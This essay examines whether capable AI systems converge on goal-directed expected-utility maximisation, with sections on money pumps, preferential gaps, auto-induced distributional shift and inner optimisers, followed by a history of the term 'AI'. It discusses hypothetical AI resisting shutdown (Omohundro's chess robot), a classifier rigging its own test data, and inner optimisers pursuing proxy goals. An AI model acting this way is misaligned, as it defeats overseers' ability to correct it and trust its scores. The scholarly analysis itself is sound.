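Smolin and Wilder found that a single belief explains the answers of stronger models better than those of weaker ones. An older argument implies that any such trend should continue. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would come to act like agents that maximise expected utility. Even a chess-playing robot, he warned, would resist being switched off and try to get more computing power, since both would help it win at chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other writers on AI safety later developed the argument, which has four steps:

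1. Training and competition select for performance.
2. A system that violates the axioms of expected utility performs worse than it could.
3. So capable systems come to satisfy the axioms, however people built them.
4. A system that satisfies the axioms pursues goals in the world.

The conclusion is a version of convergent rationality, the thesis that AI systems become more like goal-directed rational agents as they become more capable. If it is true, a planner and a trained network will behave more alike as they improve, and how people built them will matter less.

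### Three dollars for nothing

The usual argument for the second step is an imaginary series of trades called a money pump. Suppose a robot has a permit for charging bay A. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap a permit for one it prefers. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The robot accepts each offer because it prefers the new permit, but it ends up with permit A again and 3 dollars poorer. The trader can then repeat the trades.

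A robot that foresees the whole series of trades can escape if its first refusal ends the trading. When it holds C, it knows that if it accepted B, it would then pay to swap B for A. It prefers C to A, so it stops at C, having paid one dollar for a permit that it prefers to its old one. But in 2000 the philosopher Włodek Rabinowicz described a pump that works even on an agent with foresight. The trader makes three offers, even if the robot refuses some of them, and each time offers the permit that the robot prefers to the one it holds. The robot will accept the last offer, because nothing follows it. Working backwards, it will also accept the second. So if it accepts the first offer it will end with A, and if it refuses it will end with B. It prefers A to B, so it accepts, and pays 3 dollars in total for the permit it started with. Refusing all three offers would be better, but the robot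 can't rely on itself to refuse the later ones.

The money pump argument applies to circular preferences, which violate transitivity. The other axioms each need a separate argument, and the philosopher Adam Bales noted in 2023 that nobody had found one for continuity that ends in a certain loss. The robot that accepts any delay to avoid even the smallest chance of injuring someone would wait a minute for a trader to remove a one-in-a-hundred risk, and another minute to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be a poor use of time, but each trade gives the robot an outcome it prefers.

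### Preferences with gaps

The most disputed axiom is completeness. Defenders of Omohundro's argument often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the cited theorems and concluded that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but it doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

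An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose the delivery robot prefers neither a quick, noisy trip nor a slow, quiet one. If it is indifferent, making the noisy trip a minute shorter will make it prefer that trip. If it has no way of weighing noise against time, it may still prefer neither. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

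A robot with such a gap can lose by trading. It might give up a noisy trip of 20 minutes for the quiet one, then give up the quiet one for a noisy trip of 21 minutes. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a worse trip than it started with. It doesn't have to make both swaps, though, and Thornley proposes a policy that prevents the loss. Under this policy, the robot never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It therefore refuses the 21-minute trip after turning down the 20-minute one, and keeps the quiet trip.

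He also shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as they are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up X in order to choose between Y and Z. The policy could conflict with its preferences only by ruling out Y because it is worse than X, leaving the agent with Z, which is worse than Y. But by transitivity, Z would then be worse than X too. The agent would have foreseen that both were worse and kept X.

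Several readers objected to the title because von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about coherent preferences. Thornley's point about what the theorems prove doesn't depend on what they are called. Charlie Steiner's more serious objection was that an agent that sticks to its past choices will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete, and that decision theory is about what agents do. Thornley replied that the agent may take a very long time to look this way, or may never do so. Once the robot has chosen the noisy trip over the quiet one, it has to act as if it prefers the noisy trip to a slightly worse quiet one, but it can still have no preference between the noisy trip and a slightly better quiet one.

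Another reader found a case in which the policy gives bad advice. Suppose the robot turns down route A, which takes 30 minutes, and tries route B, but finds the door locked and now faces a 60-minute trip. Somebody then offers it a lift that would get it there in 31 minutes altogether. Taken literally, the policy forbids the robot to accept, because 31 minutes is worse than the 30 it turned down. Thornley agreed and restricted the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

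His argument refutes the claim that only complete preferences can protect an agent from dominated strategies, but it is less useful for predicting which agents training will produce. To follow the policy, an agent has to remember what it has turned down, and one commenter pointed out that memory takes resources. A language model that keeps no notes would forget its refusals at the end of each conversation. The policy also assumes that the agent knows which offers are coming. When somebody objected that an agent without this knowledge would do better to treat the gaps in its preferences as indifference, Thornley answered that complete preferences don't protect such an agent either.

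### Whether training removes inconsistencies

Training will not remove even a harmful inconsistency if the harm never affects the score. Bales makes a similar point about exploitation. A money pump harms a system only if somebody knows its preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do so. Such a person would usually have easier methods, such as lying, using economic power or exploiting better knowledge of the market, all of which work even on an agent that satisfies every axiom.

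Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that developers could spend on teaching the system more about finance, which might protect its money better. No computer can calculate the expected utility of every action over every detailed possibility, so a system has to use a coarser description of the world or an approximation. Bales adds the example of company boards, which decide by majority vote despite hard competition. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies seem to put up with this because it rarely harms them much, or because voting has other advantages.

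A defender of Omohundro can reply that reinforcement learning penalises some inconsistencies without any trader. A delivery robot that walks from the stairs to the lift, then to the ramp and back to the stairs, arrives late and loses reward, so training will tend to remove the habit. This reply works for circles that waste time during training, but not for choices that never come up there, and the axioms cover preferences among all possible lotteries. Bales concludes only that the risk of exploitation pushes systems towards maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they are likely to meet. We would expect such limited pressure to produce language models like those whose preferences looked orderly in one question format but unstable across formats.

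### From consistency to goals

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that satisfying all four axioms does not by itself imply that a system pursues goals in any ordinary sense. For example, a creature that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else, where a situation includes the whole history of the world up to that moment. One can construct such a function for any behaviour, just as an observer can find one for a stone. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts this reasoning, and so does a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, though the reply's author thinks Shah missed an important connection between the axioms and goals.

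Grace (2021) answers in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while people who worry about AI want to know what is likely. Pressure towards consistency could make some kinds of behaviour much more common without making any kind impossible.

She also denies that an observer can make a system coherent by inventing a utility function for it. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers settle their argument. Similarly, the twitching creature may have preferences that conflict with its twitching, and if it can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change.

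Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes he can't attend and fewer hours than he had for $5. If the program actually wants both to get better memberships and to save money, but weighs these differently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. An observer could also say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

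Grace describes three ways such waste can lead to change. The program may correct itself, its makers may correct or replace it, or more coherent programs may outcompete it. She expects the corrected system to resemble the old one but to work against itself less. A creature that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen is more likely to settle on trading about twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue red balls more effectively because it no longer wastes effort. This supplies the link to goals missing from Shah's argument, though Grace presents it as a plausible guess. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years.

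Her account fits some learned systems better than others. The delivery robot with fixed weights can't examine its preferences, so any correction has to come from its developers or from competition. Grace concedes that the argument may not apply directly to a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways and nothing like preferences. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed systems, because they want things done and will train systems to do them. That is a better reason than the axioms to expect capable systems to pursue goals, but it depends on what people choose to train.

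### A classifier that could change its own test

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) asks whether the tendency would appear even in systems that nobody trained to act on the world. He considers a supervised learner whose only aim is accuracy. Suppose it reads handwritten digits, and 4 per cent of its test images are so smudged that they could equally well be a 4 or a 9. It would guess about half of these correctly, so the best score it can expect is about 98 per cent. But if it could replace the test images with pictures of the digit 1, it would score 100 per cent by always answering "1". An agent that cared only about accuracy would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners don't seem to, even when they have the opportunity.

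He describes this restraint in three ways: the learner may be ignorant of the strategy, indifferent to it, or built in a way that makes it irrationally blind or averse to it. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that, with enough capacity and training pressure, the learner would overcome this limitation and start changing its test data.

The ordinary training procedure gives a reason to doubt that prediction. If a network's outputs influence which examples it receives, a change in its weights affects its average error in two ways. It changes the network's answers to a given set of examples, and it changes which examples arrive. In symbols, the average error is

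L(w) = average of err(w, x) over examples x drawn from D(w),

where w stands for the weights, err(w, x) for the error on example x, and D(w) for the distribution of examples that results when the network has those weights. Ordinary supervised training treats D as fixed and calculates only how w changes err. A bigger network trained this way will answer more accurately, but the calculation still leaves out the effect on D.

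Krueger suspects that imperfect agents sometimes make themselves more rational, but only up to a limit that depends on how they started. He compares this to counting, where someone who keeps adding 1 passes every whole number but never reaches infinity. His main argument against the thesis is that designers seem able to choose how rational a system is, for instance by making it care only about the next moment or by giving it a false model of its surroundings that it can't revise. But he also recalls a learner without memory that stored information in its surroundings, which suggests that a system can sometimes get around a limit its designers thought they had set. A commenter remembered a similar case in which a simulated robot used the position of its arms as memory.

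Another commenter described how an agent might design a successor without a flaw that it can't correct in itself. In the example, an agent is certain that 51 is prime and can't change its mind, but is otherwise perfectly rational. It has no reason to build this belief into its successor, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor will instead discover that 51 is 3 × 17. Inconsistent preferences are different. As Bales points out, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can make its successor consistent only by leaving out one of these preferences. If it reverses the preference for C over A, the successor will pay to give up C for A, which the original agent considers a loss.

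The commenters also disagreed about whether any general tendency exists. One pictured the possible sets of goals and inclinations as a landscape. On Krueger's thesis, the land slopes down towards goal-directed agency, so a system that changes at all tends to move that way. The commenter thought the land was flat, so a system might drift into dangerous territory by accident, but nothing in particular would pull it there.

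### When learners exploit their own influence

Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike followed up the question with experiments in "Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" (2020). The title refers to cases where a learner can score better by changing the data or situations it will meet later. The experiments tested which learning algorithms would do this when the designers intended the learner to optimize only its immediate result.

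One of their tests was a repeated game modelled on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent in effect plays against its past and future selves. In a version with simpler numbers, suppose that in each round an agent can either take 1 point or invest and receive 2 points in the next round. A learner that maximises only its present reward should always take the point, because investing adds nothing to the current round's reward. If it invests anyway, it is exploiting its influence on later rounds.

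The result depended on the training method. In population-based training, many copies of a learner run at once, and the algorithm periodically replaces the lowest-scoring copies with altered versions of the best ones. Suppose it compares them after ten rounds. A copy that always takes has 10 points. One that always invests has 18, since it receives 2 points in every round except the first. The rule that adjusts each copy still uses only the present reward, but the rule that selects among copies favours the investors. Krueger and colleagues found that learners trained this way sometimes did learn to invest, although each was supposed to be short-sighted. They also found that Q-learning, the method behind DQN, sometimes produced investors when set to ignore future rewards.

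They then simulated a system that recommends articles. Users' interests shifted in response to what they saw, and satisfied users came back more often. When the researchers added a strong outer selection process of the same kind, the recommender improved its predictions partly by changing its audience. As a remedy, they kept moving the learners between environments. If a learner acted in one environment for a later benefit, the next learner there received that benefit instead. Selection therefore no longer rewarded such behavior, and the learners passed the tests.

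The experiments give some support to both sides. With population-based training, the far-sighted behaviour depended on a selection process that measured results over a longer period. That is some evidence against the strong thesis that any sufficiently powerful learner should find the strategy without such help. But Q-learning sometimes produced far-sighted learners without such a process, so designers can't rule out the behaviour just by keeping long-term measurement out of training. In the population-based tests, the designers specified a short-sighted learner and sometimes got a far-sighted one by adding what might look like a routine improvement. In language models trained on long tasks, far-sighted behaviour doesn't have to arise by accident, because developers deliberately reward later results.

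### Optimisers inside a network

A learned system might also become more rational internally, even if the algorithm that trains it never changes. Evan Hubinger and colleagues discussed this possibility in "Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2019). An inner optimiser, in their sense, is a learned system that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by some standard represented inside it. This search is separate from the learning algorithm's search for weights.

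They argue that training may favour such systems because a search procedure can be short. Consider a building with 100 doors, each open or locked. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, so no network could store the best route for each. A procedure that checks which doors are open and searches for the shortest route takes less than a page of code. If training tends to find simple solutions and the task is varied enough, training may produce a network that searches. Krueger considered this the strongest argument he knew for inner optimisers, and thought the picture broadly correct.

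The argument leaves out everything between a complete list and a general search. A network might combine a few hundred rules of thumb, such as "avoid the east wing in the evening", and do nearly as well. Search also takes many steps in sequence, while a network has a fixed number of layers to produce each output. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for fast solutions would make inner optimisers less likely. A language model that writes out its reasoning can search for longer, because each word it writes gives it another pass through the layers.

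Some direct evidence suggests that networks can learn to look ahead. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, while it chose moves without the program's separate search procedure. In selected positions, a simple statistical probe of the network's internal activity could identify the best move two turns ahead 92 per cent of the time. Interfering with the activity that carried this information harmed the network's choice of current move more than similar interference elsewhere did. However, the network had learned from games played with the search procedure, so its training taught it to imitate the results of looking ahead.

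If a network does contain an optimiser, the optimiser may judge options by a different standard from the one its developers used. Suppose the brightest lights always marked the shortest route during training. The robot that searches for routes might then aim for short trips, or for the doors with the brightest lights, and both versions would earn the same reward until somebody changed the lights. The argument therefore supports only part of Omohundro's conclusion. It gives a reason to expect capable networks to search for ways to reach goals, but no reason to expect those goals to form a single consistent ranking of all possible outcomes.

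### What success at many goals requires

Some recent theorems show what must be true of an agent if it is capable. In "General Agents Contain World Models" (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a model as the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the current state completely, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They also assume that for every goal up to a certain number of steps, the agent's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

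The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer asks the delivery robot to try the door on route B in 100 independent trials, and to find it open either at most k times or more than k times. The robot must commit to one of these goals with its first action, such as turning left or right. If the door is open with probability 0.8, a competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 95. It will switch somewhere near 80, and the observer can estimate the probability from the switching point. The number of times the door is open typically differs from 80 by about 4, so a robot that switched at 60 would fail far too often when k was just above 60. With 10,000 trials, the typical difference is 40, which is only 0.4 per cent of the trials, so success at longer goals requires a more accurate model.

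Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any such model. For example, if the robot trained only to choose between routes A and B chooses well, an observer can infer from its choice of B that the door is open more than three-quarters of the time, but not whether the probability is 0.8 or 0.9.

In an earlier paper, published in 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that keeps doing well, with low regret, across a large enough set of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Their proof assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward but not the variables it has to model, so it doesn't cover a robot that can lock doors or Krueger's classifier with access to its test data.

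These results challenge the view that learned systems have nothing like beliefs. A sufficiently versatile robot must behave in a way that depends on the probability 0.8, even if that number can't be read anywhere in its network. But a model that an observer can calculate from an agent's choices may not exist as a separate part of the network, so the theorems don't settle whether the robot reasons with it. They also assume that the agent is already competent, which is what training would have to achieve. No present language model strictly meets their conditions, since it has access to only a small part of a world that keeps changing.

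The theorems have still less to do with preferences. In the 2025 theorem, somebody else supplies each goal, and the agent only has to be good at reaching it. A robot that met every condition would have learned how often each door in the building was open, but it could still have no preference between the quick, noisy trip and the slow, quiet one until somebody told it which to take.

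## Whether learned systems should be called AI

The use of "AI" has changed several times since 1955. Any newspaper today would call the trained delivery robot AI, but in the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks. People who insist that learned systems are or are not "really" AI usually have only one of those uses in mind.

### A name chosen over its rivals

John McCarthy, an assistant professor at Dartmouth College, introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a workshop the following summer. He could have used other names, as the historian Thomas Haigh explains in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). Norbert Wiener's "cybernetics" covered feedback and control in animals and machines. McCarthy and Claude Shannon were already collecting papers on "automata", and British researchers held a symposium on the "Mechanization of Thought Processes"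 in 1958. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes McCarthy's 1988 recollection that he had wanted to get away from cybernetics. He thought its emphasis on feedback was a mistake, and he didn't want to treat Wiener as a guru or have to talk to him.

The new name, "artificial intelligence", came with a narrower idea of machine thought. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* (1949) counted all computers as thinking machines, because they handled information and controlled the order of their own operations. McCarthy and his colleagues were interested only in tasks that computers could not yet do, such as using language and forming concepts. Haigh points out that tasks therefore left the field as ordinary programming advanced. Phones can now beat chess grandmasters and plan routes, and few people think this requires intelligence.

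AI's founding document, the Dartmouth proposal, rests on the conjecture that a machine can simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" (quoted in Luc Julia's book *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*). It also lists "neuron nets" among its topics. The proposal therefore gives no grounds for excluding learned systems from AI.

### The decades without neural networks

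In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, which learned to recognise simple images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Newell and Simon, but those four and their students came to control the field. Cardon and colleagues report that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of the money that the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA spent on AI between 1964 and 1974.

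In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what such networks could not do. Their best-known example has the same form as the door rule in which the door is locked when either the light is on or the trolley is outside, but not both. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t would have to fire for the light alone (w₁ > t) and for the trolley alone (w₂ > t). It would also have to not fire when neither is true (0 ≤ t) or when both are (w₁ + w₂ ≤ t). But the first two conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t is at least t, so the last condition fails. A second layer of units removes the limitation, but methods for training one were not widely known until the 1980s.

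Cardon and colleagues measured the shift by using keywords to collect about 65,000 publications on symbolic methods and 106,000 on neural networks, then comparing how much later work cited each group. Neural networks were cited more in the early years, symbolic methods from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks again after that. The keywords are rough, since "Lisp" also finds papers about programming in general, but Haigh's reading of the textbooks suggests the same pattern.

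Learning researchers kept their distance from AI partly because they had been excluded, but also because many saw themselves as specialists in pattern recognition and worked in engineering departments. Haigh's *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) describes how the collapse of the expert-systems market in the late 1980s stigmatised the name "AI", which gave them another reason to avoid it. Researchers presented neural networks as machine learning, deep learning or big data, and their own conference, founded in 1987, outgrew the main American AI conference. When Michael Wooldridge invited machine-learning specialists to help run the leading European AI conference in 2011, few were interested. Whether work counted as AI also depended on the institution. ARPA treated speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not use the term for its own speech-recognition group, whose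 statistical methods transformed the field.

### Why the name came back

The success of AlexNet in 2012 started a rush of investment in neural networks, and within a few years their makers were calling them AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh finds this odd because the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names. He attributes the choice to popular culture. "Large language model" sounds technical, but most people know artificial intelligence from films and novels. The founders of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were also predicting machines with general, superhuman intelligence, and the old name made those predictions easier to believe.

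Haigh presents this as his own belief, and it leaves out a simpler cause. Learned systems had begun to do things promised in the 1955 proposal, especially using language. Some of the researchers were also returning to their former field. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, who led the revival of neural networks, had trained in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh.

The history does not fully support either side of the dispute. The claim that AI properly means symbolic methods fits only a period of about thirty years, but anyone who says that machine learning has always been AI has to explain why so many of its practitioners refused the name.

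### Jordan's three projects

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in 2018 that Norbert Wiener's programme had come to dominate under John McCarthy's term, "artificial intelligence". His essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", which the *Harvard Data Science Review* republished with commentaries in 2019, argues that the term conflates three projects. Human-imitative AI tries to build machines with human-level intelligence. Intelligence augmentation extends people's abilities, as a search engine extends memory. Intelligent infrastructure connects data, devices and people in large systems such as transport and medicine.

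Jordan starts with an ultrasound scan of his unborn child. A geneticist saw white spots near the heart and said they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. A further test could settle the matter, but it carried a 1 in 300 risk of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done about ten years earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the newer machine was displaying noise as spots.

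Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the risk before the scan was 1 in 115, or odds of 1 to 114. If the old machine showed spots in 30 per cent of affected fetuses and 5 per cent of the others, seeing spots multiplies the odds by 6, giving 6 to 114, or 1 in 20. Now suppose the new machine's noise raises these figures to 48 and 30 per cent. Seeing spots then multiplies the odds by only 1.6, so the risk is about 1 in 72. The doctor, reasoning correctly from the old figure, would still put it at 1 in 20.

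Jordan blamed the medical system for carrying a statistic from one place to another without any record of how people had obtained it. He thought other hospitals were making the same mistake every day and that healthy babies had died as a result. From such cases he argued that progress in imitating humans has been limited, and that further progress would not be enough to build good infrastructure because people reason poorly about uncertainty on a large scale. He also argued that imitating humans isn't necessary for this work, just as chemical engineers did not need an artificial chemist to build factories. He therefore objected that using one name for all three projects draws attention to imitating humans, which he considered the wrong one to emphasize.

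The first premise was reasonable in 2018 but is now out of date. Language models hold long conversations and write working software, and developers trained them largely by having them imitate human text. A single model can also belong to several of Jordan's categories, since it may imitate a person, help a doctor and run inside a hospital's records system. The other two premises have held up better. A person found the fault in the scan by asking an unusually good question, and a capable model might ask it too. But neither could answer it unless somebody had recorded the old machine's resolution, and keeping such records is a matter of infrastructure.

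The commentators mostly added to Jordan's list of neglected subjects. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz called for expertise in people and societies. Andrew Lo, a financial economist, wrote that "artificial stupidity" might be more useful than artificial intelligence, because software that helps investors has to anticipate their panics and other mistakes. In his rejoinder, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics", Jordan turned to markets, which coordinate many people's decisions without a central decision-maker. The delivery robot example shows why coordination needs separate attention. If a hundred robots each learn correctly that route B is quicker and all set off at once, they will jam the door.

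Michael I. Jordan restated the case in "A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI" (2025). He argues that developers take human cognition as their standard, but much of human intelligence has social and cultural origins, and a technology's social effects should be part of its design from the beginning. He now uses "AI" in his own title, which seems right because his complaint is about what researchers try to build, and they could rename the field and still neglect markets and medical records.

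### The charge that the label misleads

Other critics object to the word itself. Their argument has four steps:

1. People who read that a product is AI tend to expect a machine that understands and reasons as humans do.
2. Learned systems do not understand or reason in that way.
3. People with this expectation trust, buy and regulate the products badly.
4. So whoever describes the products should use a different name.

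Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon, complained in "From AI to ML to AI" (2018) that researchers had begun to call their machine-learning work AI, although their methods were the same. He argued that because "AI" also names an aspiration, readers credit existing tools with abilities that researchers only hope to build. In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt found a similar problem in technical papers, where researchers gave narrow procedures suggestive names such as "curiosity".

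LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) develop this charge most fully in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy is a word's having several related meanings. They call it strategic when speakers benefit from leaving more than one meaning open. They coin the term "glosslighting" for using a familiar word in a special technical sense, so that listeners take away the familiar meaning while the speaker can retreat to the technical one when challenged. They argue that "AI" has worked partly in this way since McCarthy chose it to attract attention and money.

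One example from LaCroix and colleagues is an influential 2022 paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning", though the text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Another example is the term "alignment". Programmers called unintended behaviour in a rule-based program a bug, but a learned system that does something unintended is called "misaligned", which sounds like a conflict of values. Such wording counts as glosslighting, even if nobody intends to deceive, if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward the speaker for it. LaCroix and colleagues hold that a disclaimer in a footnote does not excuse it.

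They show convincingly that the opportunity and the incentive exist, but they do not measure what listeners come to believe. Markus Langer and colleagues measured this in 2022 in two experiments with 397 and 622 participants. They described automated decision systems with different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence", and found that the wording affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much people trusted them. This gives the first premise some support.

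The label "AI" is not the only reason people overestimate these systems. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum was shocked by how seriously people took his program ELIZA, which did little more than turn their own words into questions. They were responding to the conversation, not to a label. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, submitted a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented, then asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions and submitted those too. Haigh blames the label for his troubles, but Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine. He trusted it as a source of records, so a more modest name might not have prevented his mistake.

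The second premise combines claims that need different evidence. The experiments don't suggest that language models reason just as people do, and the model that described the schoolbook method of adding 36 and 59 did not use it. Yet a model that first identifies Texas as the state containing Dallas, and then Austin as its capital, does more than the critics' language often implies. LaCroix and colleagues describe a so-called agentic system as simply a loop that generates text, calls tools and repeats, with no new agency in it. They describe the loop accurately, but by Butlin's definition the system's agency also depends on whether the model inside the loop has learned to choose commands for their later effects.

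Speakers can also exploit ambiguity to understate what a model can do. "It's just statistics" is true in the narrow sense that developers fit the model to data. A listener may take it to mean that the model can do no more than a spreadsheet, and if someone points to what the model has done, the speaker can retreat to the narrow sense. The test that LaCroix and colleagues apply to "reasoning" should apply to this phrase too.

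### Applied statistics and SALAMI

The argument's fourth step requires a better name than "AI" for learned systems. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2023 that "artificial intelligence" was a poor choice of words in the 1950s, and that he would have called it "applied statistics". He also objected to verbs such as "learn" and "know" because he thought they suggest sentience where there is none.

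His name suits the way language models learn to predict text. Training adjusts the weights to make

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is the i-th word fragment in a text of n fragments, and p is the probability the model gave it after reading the earlier ones. This is the statistician's method of maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. But it describes how developers fit the model, and it leaves open what the fitted model does with the word "Dallas".

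Haigh objects that the dominant AI methods from the 1960s to the 1980s drew nothing from statistics or probability, so Chiang's name for the field would have been wrong for most of its first decades. The name would also leave out every explicit reasoner in use today.

In 2019, Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, proposed a name that avoids this problem. SALAMI stands for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", and the last two words cover theorem provers. He wanted to make exaggerated claims sound absurd, so he asked whether a salami could have emotions or whether a person could fall in love with one. But the name makes true claims sound just as absurd, so it doesn't help listeners tell which claims are false. "A salami proved the theorem" sounds silly, although machines have been proving theorems since the Logic Theorist.

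A neutral substitute for "AI" is hard to find. LaCroix and colleagues object even to "language model", because non-specialists may think it means a model of what language means. They prefer literal descriptions, and cite the AI researcher Drew McDermott. In the 1970s he suggested that programmers tempted to name a procedure UNDERSTAND should call it something like G0034, then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood. This is an excellent practice inside a program, but a hospital that has to tell patients what read their scans needs an ordinary word.

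### What curve fitting leaves out

Judea Pearl and Gary Marcus object for a different reason: they take the original aim of AI seriously and argue that learning from data alone cannot achieve it. Pearl won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for bringing probability into AI, so he isn't defending the old logic-based programs. But in the networks he developed in the 1980s, human experts specify how one thing depends on another. He has dismissed deep learning as "just fitting a curve to data".

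His main reason is the difference between seeing and doing. Suppose a cleaner is in the building a fifth of the time, and while she works she keeps the hall light on and the door on route B locked. A robot that only watches will learn that the door is never locked when the light is off. But if the robot switches the light off itself, the door will still be locked with probability 0.2, because the light does not control the lock. The robot would have observed the same pattern if the light did control the lock. To tell the two cases apart, it needs an assumption about causes or a chance to press the switch.

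Pearl's point is correct for a system that only observes, but many learned systems do more. A reinforcement learner acts and observes the results. A language model is trained on text that includes reports by people who ran experiments and drew causal conclusions. Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview that such text contains causal information that raw observations lack, though this doesn't show that models use it reliably.

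In a 2018 critique that Cardon and colleagues summarise, Marcus listed many weaknesses of deep learning. He said it could interpolate between known examples but performed poorly in new kinds of situation. It also needed huge amounts of labelled data, could not use existing knowledge or build up abstract rules, and was opaque. He wanted to combine it with symbolic methods.

Several of these objections are now weaker. Current language models can apply a rule that first appears in the prompt, without labelled examples. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The networks are still opaque, however. Many of the best systems also now call calculators, program interpreters or theorem provers, so Marcus can fairly say that developers have taken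 part of his advice.

The same caution applies to the tests in Haigh's 2025 column. He gave ChatGPT six variants of the Monty Hall puzzle, and it failed them all. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning a car from 1/3 to 2/3. In one variant, ChatGPT recommended switching even though the open door had revealed the car. These were good tests of that system, and they showed that it was copying answers from a familiar pattern. But Haigh ran them before reasoning models were in wide use, so they no longer support a general claim that language models only fake their reasoning.

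Even where Pearl and Marcus are right, their objections don't imply that learned systems fall outside AI, because a field includes incomplete attempts at its goal.

### An aim and a set of methods

Defenders of the label usually argue that machine learning is a branch of AI. Russell and Norvig define the field by its aim of building agents that do the right thing, and machine learning is one way to pursue that aim. The argument is sound, but it applies to the research field. The public dispute is mostly about products, and a product of AI research is not necessarily an AI.

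In "Philosophy of AI: A Structured Overview" (2025), the philosopher Vincent Müller distinguishes "AI" as the research programme that aims to create intelligent machines from "AI" as a set of methods in computer science for tasks such as perception, planning and learning. We can ask whether the research programme has succeeded yet, but a system counts as AI in the second sense if it uses those methods, however stupid it is. Julia can therefore publish a book denying that AI exists while a company truthfully advertises that its camera uses AI.

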